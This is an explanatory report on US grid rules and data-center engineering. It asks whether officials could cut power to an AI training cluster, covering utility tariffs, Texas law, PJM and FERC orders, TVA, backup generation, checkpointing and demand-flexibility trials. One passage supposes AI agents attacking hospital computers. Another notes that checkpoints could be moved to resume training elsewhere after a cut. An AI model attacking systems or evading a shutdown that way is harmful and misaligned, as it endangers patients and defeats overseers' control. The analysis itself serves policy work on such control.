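Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders are "probably a win-win". The data center pays to run its generators, but it helps prevent an outage that would be costly for everyone and bad for the industry's reputation. This argument is persuasive if the generators run for a few hours a year, but much less so if a site would have to bring in fuel by truck for several days.

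Junbo Zhao, a power systems engineer at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that running backup generators during heat waves is not a long-term solution. He wants more generation, technology to relieve congested lines, and closer coordination between data centers and grid operators. Coordination matters when data centers switch to backup power. In July 2026, a group of them in northern Virginia disturbed the grid when they abruptly made the switch on their own.

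## Grid and state rules for cutting off large customers, 2025 and 2026

A data center can lose grid power without an order from DOE. The local utility, or the transmission company if the site connects directly to high-voltage lines, can disconnect it for the reasons given in its tariff, the document that sets the company's prices and terms of service. A state commission approves the tariff of an investor-owned utility, while a publicly owned one usually answers to its own board or a city council.

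Tariffs vary, but most let the utility stop service for reasons like these:

- The customer has not paid, and the utility has given notice.
- The customer's equipment is dangerous or disturbs the supply to others.
- Someone has tampered with the meter or taken power without permission.
- The utility has to repair its lines.
- The grid is short of power or unstable.
- A government body with the necessary authority has ordered the disconnection.

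Several of these reasons have nothing to do with a shortage, but none covers what a customer's computers are doing. Dangerous equipment here means something like faulty wiring. Texas's customer protection rules, for example, let a utility disconnect a customer without notice for a known dangerous condition, but only while the condition lasts. A utility that cut off an AI company because it feared the company's model would probably face a complaint to the state commission and a claim for breach of contract.

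The clause on government orders is more useful to an official who wants a site disconnected, because it protects a utility that obeys. But the official still needs another law to authorize the order.

Interruptible customers receive payments or lower rates for letting the utility interrupt their service under conditions set in their contracts, usually when supply is tight or wholesale prices are high.

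Utilities wrote most of these terms before single customers used as much power as a city. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM now forecasts 32 GW of demand growth between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. Since 2025, legislators, regulators and grid operators have been writing separate rules for the largest customers, and much of the debate is about who should lose power first.

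### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires data centers and other large, non-critical users on ERCOT's transmission grid to accept curtailment when utilities are shedding firm load, Utility Dive reported. Legislators had the February 2021 blackouts in mind. Millions of households lost power during that month's freeze while lights stayed on at some industrial sites, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

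The best-known threshold in Texas Senate Bill 6 is 75 MW. A customer that asks to connect more than that at a single site must follow new connection rules, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas can lower the figure, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The duty to accept curtailment applies instead to all non-critical loads that take service at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Under that description, a new 60 MW data center connected to transmission lines would be covered, while a much larger one that connected in 2024 would not.

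Utilities must write protocols for curtailing large loads and install any equipment they need to do it in advance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Butler Snow says the utility must also confer with the customer about the process where it can. A utility would probably want a switch it can operate remotely, since sending a crew to each site during a blackout would take too long.

The mandatory cuts apply when a shortage is so severe that utilities are already cutting off firm customers. Pillsbury's description of the protocols also mentions "emergencies", which could cover more situations, but Butler Snow and Utility Dive both tie the cuts to firm load shedding. On their reading, the law mainly affects which customers lose power in a blackout that would happen anyway.

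Under the House committee's version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6* (2025), ERCOT could also direct a utility to make a large customer either run its backup generators or reduce its load. ERCOT would first have to use its other services, except those that steady the grid's frequency. The committee wrote that the provision did not authorize anyone to break emissions limits. DOE's backup orders give relief from such limits, so a Texas data center whose permit allows few hours of diesel generation might still need a DOE order to run its generators for long.

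The law also has a voluntary program in which customers of 75 MW or more can reduce demand or switch to backup generation when asked. Pillsbury notes that if a data center shares a site with an existing power plant, the commission can require the data center to reduce its power use during grid stress and the plant to make capacity available to ERCOT.

The commission opened its project to implement the law on June 30, 2025. The law firm McGuireWoods noted that legislators had given the commission significant discretion, so the law's practical effect depends heavily on the commission's rules. The threshold for large customers was still 75 MW in the rulemaking that Inside Climate News covered.

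Senate Bill 6 addresses only shortages and grid emergencies, but the equipment it requires would work at any time. An official with legal authority from another source could have a utility use it to disconnect one data center quickly without disconnecting its neighbors. Before the law, the utility might have had to black out a whole district or send someone to the substation.

### What governors can do

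Many states let the governor restrict energy use during an energy emergency. Michigan's 1982 law applies only when there is a present or impending energy shortage. A governor could use it to limit data centers' consumption during a shortage, but not because an AI model posed a danger.

Texas has a broader disaster law, Chapter 418 of the Government Code. It works like this:

1. The governor declares a disaster after finding that one has occurred or is imminent. A disaster means widespread or severe damage, injury or loss from any natural or man-made cause. The examples in the law include storms, extreme heat, explosions, cybersecurity events and energy emergencies.
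2. The declaration lasts up to 30 days. The governor can renew it, and the legislature can end it.
3. While it lasts, the governor can suspend state regulations that would hinder the response. The governor can also commandeer or use private property if that is necessary to cope with the disaster, and the owner can claim compensation.

The chapter defines an energy emergency as a temporary shortage of petroleum, natural gas or liquid fuels. A shortage of electricity alone would therefore have to qualify under the broader definition of a disaster, as it easily could in a winter storm.

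A governor could also use this power for purposes other than relieving a shortage. If AI agents in a Texas data center were attacking hospital computers, the governor could declare a disaster on the basis of a cybersecurity event and try to take control of the building or the substation that supplies it. The owner could argue that commandeering property means taking it to use, as a state might take trucks or shelters after a hurricane, and doesn't include switching it off. The governor's position seems reasonable if the attack is under way and disconnecting the site would stop it, but it would be much weaker if the danger were a prediction about what a model might do after more training. No governor appears to have used a disaster law to disconnect a data center.

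In August 2026, Abbott paused approvals for grid connections. The pause delays new sites but does not switch off running ones, so a developer with a connected cluster could keep training. An expansion that needed a new approval would probably have to wait. State officials could delay approvals for many reasons besides reliability, but those delays would affect only future computing capacity.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

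When PJM proposed new curtailment rules in August 2026, it told Reuters that it lacked the authority to cut off individual sites and would rely on utilities and states, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. Earlier that year, FERC had denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor asking it to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large loads, RTO Insider reported.

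PJM's board announced the plan in July, after capacity auctions failed to secure enough supply. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, described a registry of large users whose electricity PJM might curtail in a shortage. PJM filed the details with FERC on August 13. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) defines a large load as a customer with a combined peak demand of 50 MW or more. The registry would cover existing and new large loads, but the curtailment rules would apply only to new ones that had not arranged enough generation. The deadline for arranging it is June 1, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

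During a shortage the plan would have worked as follows:

1. PJM would warn utilities to prepare to reduce demand from large loads.
2. It would tell each zone how much to cut, in proportion to the zone's share of new large load without new generation. If PJM needed 500 MW and a zone had 60 percent of this load, the zone would have to cut 300 MW.
3. Utilities and states would use the registry to decide which sites to reduce. A site with backup generation could switch to it.

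PJM would have taken these steps with new data centers at EEA 1, near the start of the emergency sequence and before calling on customers who are paid to reduce their demand. Under PJM's existing procedures, backup generators at data centers start only around EEA 3, near the end of the sequence. PJM offered to pay the new data centers half of an existing emergency rate for demand response, according to Tom's Hardware.

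FERC approved the registry on October 9 and rejected most of the rest of PJM's plan. It objected mainly that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC left PJM free to file a revised version. PJM would then have to explain, among other things, why data centers should lose grid power before other large users (Kearney, *Une commission américaine approuve le registre des centres de données*, a Reuters report in French translation).

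PJM can reasonably answer the charge of discrimination by saying that a new data center that brings no generation makes a shortage more likely, while PJM already plans for households that have been on the grid for decades. But a new steel mill with the same demand, or an old factory that doubled its consumption, would create the same problem. To pass a second review, a revised plan would probably have to define the customers it cuts by their effect on supply, and it would still face the objection about state authority.

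FERC Commissioner David Rosner agreed with part of PJM's aim. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that he said data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency. But he wanted state regulators to set the order of the cutoffs, and he wanted PJM to use up voluntary demand response first. PJM had proposed cutting off new data centers before using voluntary demand response.

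After the ruling, PJM has the registry but not the curtailment rules the registry was meant to support. Utilities still decide, under state rules, which customers to disconnect in a shortage.

The rejected plan was only for shortages, but the registry could have other uses because it records each site's location, size, backup generation and fuel type. T&D World reports that PJM will also collect each site's source of supply and schedule for increasing its demand. An official who wanted to cut power to a particular cluster would need much of this information. PJM planned to share the data with states, utilities and regulators, subject to confidentiality rules. But none of the items PJM listed shows what a data center's chips are computing, so an official could not use the registry to tell a cluster training a new model from one serving an existing product.

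### FERC's order on data centers beside power plants

A data center can connect to a power plant on the plant's side of the grid connection. It then takes most of its electricity from the plant, but may still need the grid when the plant fails or produces too little. PJM's tariff was unclear about what service such a site had to buy and what limits applied.

In FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued on December 18, 2025, the commission told PJM to fix this. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the four options in *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026):

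- **Ordinary network service.** PJM plans the transmission system to serve the site's full demand.
- **Interim service.** The site connects early, and accepts possible curtailment until the necessary grid upgrades are complete.
- **Firm contract demand.** The site buys a fixed amount of firm service, and protective equipment stops it from drawing more.
- **Non-firm contract demand.** The site draws power from the grid without a guarantee that it will be available.

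Perkins Coie gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center beside a 900 MW plant. The data center could buy 100 MW of firm grid service and take the rest of its power from the plant. If the plant failed, the data center would have to cut its demand by up to 900 MW or start other generators, even if the region had plenty of power that day. This limit applies because the customer agreed not to draw more from the grid than it bought, which is still an electrical reason, though not a regional shortage.

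Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM To Reform Tariff For Co-Located Generation And Load* explains that FERC based its authority on the interstate transmission system, not on any power over the data center.

In June 2026 FERC largely upheld the decision in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). It made two changes, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). First, customers with generation behind their own meters can also use the new services if they can limit what they draw from the grid. Second, certain industrial cogenerators are exempt from a 50 MW threshold in PJM's rules on "netting", which means subtracting on-site generation from a customer's grid usage. The exemption covers factories whose processes stop when their generator stops, so they do not suddenly need grid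 power. A data center normally still needs electricity when its turbine fails, so it would not qualify.

### The June 2026 orders and the replies

Also on June 18, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. The orders went to PJM, MISO, SPP, California's CAISO, New York's NYISO and ISO New England, but not to ERCOT, which falls outside most of FERC's jurisdiction.

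In the orders, FERC asked for clearer applications, protection for other customers from the cost of grid upgrades, rules for sites beside power plants, flexible service for loads that can reduce their use, and joint studies of generators and the loads they serve. The orders gave nobody new authority to disconnect a customer. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that they did not change any tariff.

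Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) reports that analysts also saw the orders' approach as protecting FERC, for now, from a lawsuit over the limits of its power. Opponents will have something more specific to challenge once FERC approves or imposes particular rules.

The grid operators filed their replies in November. The summaries below draw on *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Holland & Knight.

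| Grid operator | Proposals for flexible service or supply |
|---|---|
| PJM | Interim, firm contract and non-firm contract services, for sites that can reduce their use within five minutes |
| SPP | An existing non-firm service of up to seven years, and a new service that cuts a load to zero when local prices pass $25 per megawatt-hour |
| NYISO | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal services |
| MISO | Flexible service with a higher price trigger than SPP's, among several related filings |
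| CAISO | An interim flexible connection, with local utilities still in the lead |
| ISO New England | New power supply as a condition of firm service, and a higher price trigger than SPP's for flexible loads |

PJM's penalties are unusually strict. If a customer on one of the new services fails to follow a curtailment instruction, PJM would suspend its service for 120 days, and a second failure would end the service. Even a mistake during an emergency that lasted an afternoon could lead to the suspension. The penalties do not allow PJM to shut down a site for reasons other than breaking the conditions of the service.

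FERC is more likely to accept these services than the PJM plan it rejected in October, because customers choose them in return for a faster connection. The October plan would have imposed cuts on new loads as a class and left states to divide the cuts among retail customers. FERC had also already ordered PJM to create the three services for data centers beside power plants.

SPP's price trigger would probably apply most often. Wholesale prices can exceed $25 per megawatt-hour on an ordinary day, so a customer could lose grid service well before any emergency. SPP would offer this service for one to 10 years, and only where it needs no new network upgrades. A company training a model continuously would need its own generation for the many hours when the price was above $25. Because the trigger depends on the market price, officials could not use it to cut off a site they considered dangerous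 when power was cheap.

FERC had already accepted SPP's study process for large loads in January 2026 and its conditional service of up to seven years in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). As of December 1, FERC had not ruled on the November filings, and some comment periods were still open. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM asked for a ruling within 120 days and wanted its new services to take effect on March 16, 2027.

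### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary White House initiative introduced in March 2026 and expanded in July, mainly concerns money. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) quotes DOE as telling FERC that under the Pledge large loads "must fund" the generation and related infrastructure they require. Utilities that have signed include Dominion Energy, which serves the data centers of northern Virginia, and American Electric Power.

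The Pledge commits its signatories to "contributing to electric and community resilience". PJM quoted this phrase when it proposed that new large loads either reduce their use before other customers do or switch to their own generators. A signatory would find it awkward to refuse such a request during a heat wave.

The Pledge gives no grid operator or official the authority to cut off a data center's power, and its broad promise to contribute to resilience leaves open how many hours a generator must run and who pays for the fuel. A utility could make the promise enforceable by writing specific terms into its contract with the data center. The state commission or public power board would then have the same authority over those terms as over other retail service. The commitment as PJM used it concerns grid reliability, and nothing in it suggests that a company agreed to disconnect a cluster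 because of what it was training.

### Sites that buy federal power

The federal government both regulates and sells electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation created in 1933, generates power and sells most of it to local utilities in seven southeastern states. One of these, the city-owned Memphis Light, Gas and Water, delivers TVA power to the AI developer xAI's data center in Memphis. TVA's board approved supplying 150 MW to the site in November 2024.

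TVA has more influence over local service than an ordinary wholesale supplier. It oversees the Memphis utility's rates through its wholesale contract, and Tennessee's utility commission does not regulate them. The Memphis utility controls the final connection to the customer. A cut could therefore start with the utility, under its own terms of service, or with an instruction from TVA.

TVA's contracts let it interrupt some large customers, in some cases within minutes, in return for bill credits. Local officials have said that xAI's site takes part in demand response, which means reducing its use when TVA's system is under strain. In a worse shortage, TVA can also tell local utilities to cut firm load. It did so for the first time in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott disabled some of its power plants. TVA told each utility to cut load by a percentage and did not single out particular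 customers.

These powers are tied to the condition of the power system. Government ownership of the supplier does not turn an interruptible contract into a general right to stop service. The President has more influence over TVA than over a private utility because the President appoints its board with the Senate's consent. A board that wanted to restrict AI training could refuse new supply or seek different terms when a contract came up for renewal. An existing customer cut off without grounds in the contract could claim damages from TVA or the local utility.

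Congress gave the government one power over TVA that does not depend on a shortage. Section 20 of the 1933 TVA Act reserves the government's right to take possession of TVA property in a war or a national emergency declared by Congress, to make explosives or "for other war purposes". The government must then pay fair damages to anyone whose contract to buy power it breaks, so Congress expected that a takeover could leave existing customers without electricity. The purpose must be connected with war, and Congress must declare the emergency, so President Trump's 2025 energy emergency would not be enough. The section also would not stop the generators xAI runs on its own site.

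## What happens when a data center loses grid power

When a data center loses its grid connection, batteries and generators at the site may keep its computers running. If they don't, a training run stops at once, but the developer can usually resume it later with little lost work.

### The first seconds and minutes

Most data centers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the computers to stored energy almost instantly when the grid voltage drops. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the common designs. A centralized UPS has a battery bank and typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. Other sites put many small battery units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks with the computers. A rotary UPS has a flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

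The batteries only have to last until the backup generators are running. Diesel generators usually start within 10 to 15 seconds and can take over the load within about a minute, so many data centers have only a few minutes of battery power. If the generators fail, staff have those few minutes to shut the equipment down properly.

Cooling systems also need power. AI chips produce so much heat in a small space that they soon slow down or switch off without cooling. Batteries that run the chips but not the pumps and fans give the site very little extra time.

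A planned switch to backup generators, like the one in DOE's backup generation orders, is easier than a sudden loss of power because staff can start the generators first. In either case, the site can keep computing until it runs out of fuel or too many generators break down.

### What an interruption costs a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does, over a long series of small steps. The chips keep the latest weights in memory that goes blank without power, so developers regularly save a checkpoint to storage that keeps its contents during an outage. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, the training program's other working numbers and its position in the data.

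After an interruption, the developer loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed it. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden power cut loses 15 minutes of work on average and 30 at most. The total delay is longer because it also includes the outage and the restart. Restarting a large cluster can take hours, since staff have to restore cooling, test the machines and replace failed parts.

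Developers need checkpoints even when the power never fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware, and Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. A power cut to a whole site lasts longer than a typical hardware fault, but the developer recovers in the same way, by restarting from the last checkpoint.

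With a few minutes' warning, a developer can save a checkpoint and lose almost no work. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 trial in Phoenix in which software saved each training job immediately before pausing it. The paper treats the time this took as negligible because training jobs often run for days or weeks.

A power cut does not erase the checkpoints or affect copies stored elsewhere. Under common settings, a full checkpoint for a trillion-weight model takes up about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could send to another site in about 20 minutes. The developer could then resume training there if it had enough suitable chips, though finding them would probably be much harder than moving the file.

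### How much of an AI site has backup

An ordinary data center may run payment systems or store hospital records, so its owner usually buys enough generators for the whole building. An AI training run can wait a few hours, so its developer has less reason to pay for that much backup power.

Some companies already run AI chips without backup power. Microsoft said in November 2025 that reliable grid power at its Fairwater site in Atlanta let it do without on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips. A power cut there would stop training immediately. Microsoft was describing only the chips, so the storage and network equipment may still have backup.

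Other sites might be able to keep only some of their chips running. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe planned about 1,200 MW of data centers for OpenAI and obtained a permit for a gas plant of about 360 MW beside them. If those turbines were the only backup, they could run about 30 percent of the site. To continue a training run, OpenAI would have to adapt it to the chips that still had power, and it would go much more slowly.

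There is no good public count of how much backup power large AI sites have. In May 2026 NERC urged grid planners to find out when each large computing site would switch to its own generation, and whether the site was used for AI training or something else. Until planners have those answers, Wright's national estimate is of little use for judging how much backup power training clusters have.

### Diesel for a 1 GW site

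A data center that draws 1 GW, including its cooling, would need more than 330 diesel generators of 3 MW each, plus spares, to replace all of its grid power.

The US Energy Information Administration puts the energy in a gallon of diesel at about 137,000 British thermal units, or 40 kilowatt-hours. A large generator turns roughly 35 to 40 percent of that into electricity, which works out at 62 to 71 gallons per megawatt-hour. At 70 gallons:

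- One hour at 1,000 MW takes 70,000 gallons.
- A full day takes 1.68 million gallons, about two and a half Olympic swimming pools.

Data centers often store one to two days of fuel. The table shows how long different amounts would last if the site kept running at full power or cut its use to 300 MW by pausing most of its computing.

| Fuel on site (gallons) | At 1,000 MW | At 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
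| 500,000 | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| 1.68 million | 24 hours | 80 hours |
| 3.36 million | 48 hours | 160 hours |

Once its stored diesel runs out, the site depends on deliveries. A tanker truck carries around 8,000 gallons, so running at full power would take about 210 truckloads a day, or one every seven minutes. A supplier might manage that for a short time in good weather. It would be much harder during an ice storm, when hospitals and water plants also need diesel.

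A 1 GW site that relied on diesel generators could probably continue training through a power cut of several hours, and perhaps a day or two. In a longer cut, the developer would do better to save a checkpoint and stop.

### Sites with their own power plants

An on-site gas plant can run for months because a pipeline supplies its fuel. In July 2025 the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, permitted 15 gas turbines totaling 247 MW at xAI's Memphis site. That is more than the 150 MW of grid power TVA's board approved there. In Ohio, the pipeline company Williams set out in 2025 to build two gas plants of about 200 MW each to supply Meta's data centers directly.

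A power plant serving a data center may not keep running when it is disconnected from the grid. Many generators follow the grid's frequency, and some shut down automatically when they lose it. To run on its own, which engineers call island mode, the plant has to keep its frequency and voltage steady as the computers' demand changes. It also needs spare turbines or batteries to replace the lost power if a unit fails.

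A data center with no grid connection already generates its own power, so a grid cut has no direct effect on it. It can still lose its gas supply if a pipeline freezes or the government issues an order under the 1978 emergency laws. Large amounts of gas are difficult to store on site, so a developer that wants to protect against a pipeline cut needs turbines that can also burn oil, and oil tanks to supply them.

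### Training at several sites

Some developers train a single model at more than one site. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers, and Microsoft linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin for the same purpose.

Training across several sites commonly gives each one a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. The sites regularly combine their updates to the model. If one loses power, the others may have to pause and reload a checkpoint, but they can continue with fewer chips. Losing one of four equal sites would leave about three quarters of the computing power, so the remaining work would take about a third longer. If each site instead held a different part of the model, losing one would stop the whole run until engineers rearranged it.

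Inference, which means running a finished model for users, is easier to move. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), Williams, Colangelo and colleagues describe shifting 10 percent of live inference traffic from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois during a winter peak. Both clusters already had the model, so the software only had to send some requests to Illinois.

### When data centers leave the grid all at once

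A sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid as much as a sudden loss of supply. Power plants briefly keep producing the same amount, so their generators speed up and the frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Large enough swings can damage equipment or make other customers and generators disconnect.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The line faulted six times in 82 seconds as automatic switches repeatedly reconnected it. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

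About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. NERC found that the data centers' own equipment had moved them to backup power and that no utility had disconnected them. Much of that equipment counted voltage dips. A typical setting moves a site to backup after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. Around 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

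Grid frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that normally supports voltage. A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area in February 2025.

The next incident was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage. The high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW of demand to switch as well. The two figures total slightly more than the overall loss of about 3,800 MW, possibly because some demand returned in between.

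The loss was 3.8 percent of PJM's demand, based on PJM's later figures, which show a fall from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Early reports had estimated about 3 percent. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago and that people in Northern Virginia noticed flickering lights. Ting Labs, which runs the sensors, found that the sharpest effects lasted about two minutes. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

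The grid survived all three events, each larger than the loss of a single 1 GW site, so PJM could probably absorb the sudden disconnection of one such site on an ordinary day. The main danger, as the second wave in 2026 shows, is that one group of data centers disconnecting can cause another nearby to disconnect. Texas has a smaller, mostly separate grid, so the same loss would change its frequency more. Disconnecting several gigawatt sites at once could cause a larger loss than any that operators have handled.

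Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a power plant already at its minimum output cannot go lower. So cutting off data centers could be harder to manage on a mild night, when many plants are running low, than on a hot afternoon.

### NERC's May 2026 alert

On May 4, 2026, before the largest event, NERC issued the industry a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which is unrelated to level 3 of an Energy Emergency Alert. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) notes that it was the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history. In an April document, NERC (2026) explained that existing planning studies had not predicted the sudden losses of demand.

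NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "Essential Actions" for grid operators, planners and transmission owners. Most involve getting better information, such as how fast a site's demand can rise or fall, the voltages at which it disconnects, and when it reconnects. NERC also wants operators to set up direct communication with data centers and send them instructions in time to prevent an emergency.

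Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for not taking the actions it called for. In July FERC ordered NERC to file its first binding standards for these loads by December 31, 2026. PJM expects rules to follow in 2027 on how large a voltage dip a data center must tolerate without disconnecting. Texas's own requirements took effect on August 1.

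### Reducing power in stages

An operator can avoid most of the danger of a planned cut by lowering demand gradually. For a 1 GW site, it could work like this:

1. The grid operator tells the data center when the reduction will start and how fast it should go.
2. The developer saves a checkpoint.
3. The data center lowers its draw in small steps. Over 15 minutes, that would be about 67 MW a minute.
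4. Power plants reduce their output at the same rate, and operators adjust the voltage.
5. The utility opens the switch when the site is drawing little or nothing.

The developer should not stop the training program all at once at step 3, because thousands of chips work in sync during training and their power use can jump or collapse together. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes swings of tens of megawatts when all the chips wait for a checkpoint or a job stops. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC considers such fluctuations a "high impact" risk. If a 1 GW cluster halted its job instantly, the grid would lose most of that demand even though nobody had disconnected the cluster.

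NERC advises transmission operators to agree with large customers on how fast they can return to grid power, because a sudden gigawatt of demand would lower the grid's frequency and voltage.

A staged cut depends on the data center's cooperation, or at least on remote control of its equipment. If the owner refuses, the utility could still disconnect one building or circuit at a time, if the site's wiring allows it. That would be more abrupt than a software ramp but much less abrupt than cutting power to the whole site at once.

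### Trials of AI computing that cuts its draw

Several trials in 2025 and 2026 tested whether software could reduce an AI cluster's power use on request. The best-documented trials used software from Emerald AI, a startup whose investors include the chipmaker NVIDIA. The software can limit the power each chip uses, take chips away from a job or pause the job.

| Trial | Equipment | Size of cut | Duration |
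|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 chips | 25% | 3 hours, on two days |
| London, December 2025 | 96 chips, 130 kilowatts | 10% to 40% | 2 to 10 hours |
| Hillsboro, Oregon, announced March 2026 | Size not announced | More than 25% | At least 6 hours, on three consecutive days |

In Phoenix, the cluster ran training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. Colangelo and colleagues sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Some had to run at full speed, while the most flexible could lose up to half their average speed over three to six hours. The software lowered power over 15 minutes, held it there and then raised it over another 15. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit.

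The London trial tested faster responses. The Electric Power Research Institute and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage lines in England and Wales, sent 22 requests over five days, some with no warning. In an exercise based on a 2019 lightning strike, the cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. Williams and colleagues also recorded a 40 percent cut in about a minute. During the long reductions, high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed the others. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* presents the result as evidence that data centers can connect without major new network capacity.

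Emerald AI says its software also sustained a response for 24 hours in Oregon, but it has published less detail about that trial. The company's employees led the Phoenix and London studies, but the utilities set the targets, and in London separate meters on the racks helped to check the power readings.

I think these trials show convincingly that a cooperative operator can cut a small cluster's power by a quarter or more within minutes, but they are weaker evidence about a frontier training run. A 1 GW site is more than 7,000 times the size of the London cluster. The trials also ran many separate jobs, so the software could protect the important ones by slowing the rest. If one training run fills the whole site, every cut slows that run, and the chips have to slow down together because they wait for the slowest.

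In Phoenix, limiting the chips' power slightly had only a modest effect on speed, but deeper limits slowed jobs more. At moderate limits, training new models slowed more than fine-tuning or inference. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) reports that software can estimate, while a job is running, how much a power limit would slow it, which would help an operator choose which jobs to slow.

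Larger tests are planned. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) lists nine trial sites. At one of them, under construction in Manassas, Virginia, NVIDIA and Emerald AI plan to use the software at 96 MW. In 2024, Google worked with Omaha's public utility to reduce the power used by machine learning during three grid events. It has since signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, according to TechNewsWorld's *Google Grid Deal Helps Sate AI Energy Gluttony*.

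OpenAI has made the biggest commitment. Its agreement with Georgia Power for a planned 3.2 GW campus includes 1 GW of flexible demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*. That is about 31 percent of the campus's power, slightly above the 10 to 30 percent range that data centers typically gave in an EPRI survey cited in CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. After the full reduction, the campus could still draw 2.2 GW from the grid, enough to continue training on a very large scale.

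## The September 2026 court ruling on what counts as an emergency

On September 11, 2026, three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously threw out DOE's first order for the Campbell coal plant. They ruled that DOE can use section 202(c) only when a serious risk to the electricity supply needs an immediate response from DOE itself, because the states can't or won't deal with it in time. DOE has asked the full court to reconsider and has meanwhile ordered Campbell to stay available through February 12, 2027.

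### How the case reached the court

Anyone who objects to a section 202(c) order has to ask DOE to reconsider before going to court. In 2025 Michigan's attorney general, Minnesota, Illinois and several environmental groups did so. So did the Organization of MISO States, which represents utility regulators across the region. DOE let the legal deadline pass without acting, which counts as a denial. On July 24, 2025, the three states and nine environmental groups took the case to the D.C. Circuit.

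DOE then published a longer defense of the original order, *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025), on September 8, after the original order had expired. DOE had first justified that order by the risk of shortages in summer 2025, and on rehearing it added that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The judges later considered both reasons.

Consumers Energy joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs. At the hearing on May 15, 2026, its lawyer stressed that the judges' decision should not undermine that right, Inside Climate News reported. Rives (2026) described the hearing as the first in any court over DOE's use of section 202(c) to keep coal plants from shutting down.

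### What the two sides argued

The challengers argued that Congress wrote section 202(c) for sudden and imminent emergencies, when no other remedy is available. They said DOE can't use it to manage the long-term power supply or to overrule a decision to close a plant. They also cited grid operators' data showing enough capacity in the affected regions through at least May 2027, according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*.

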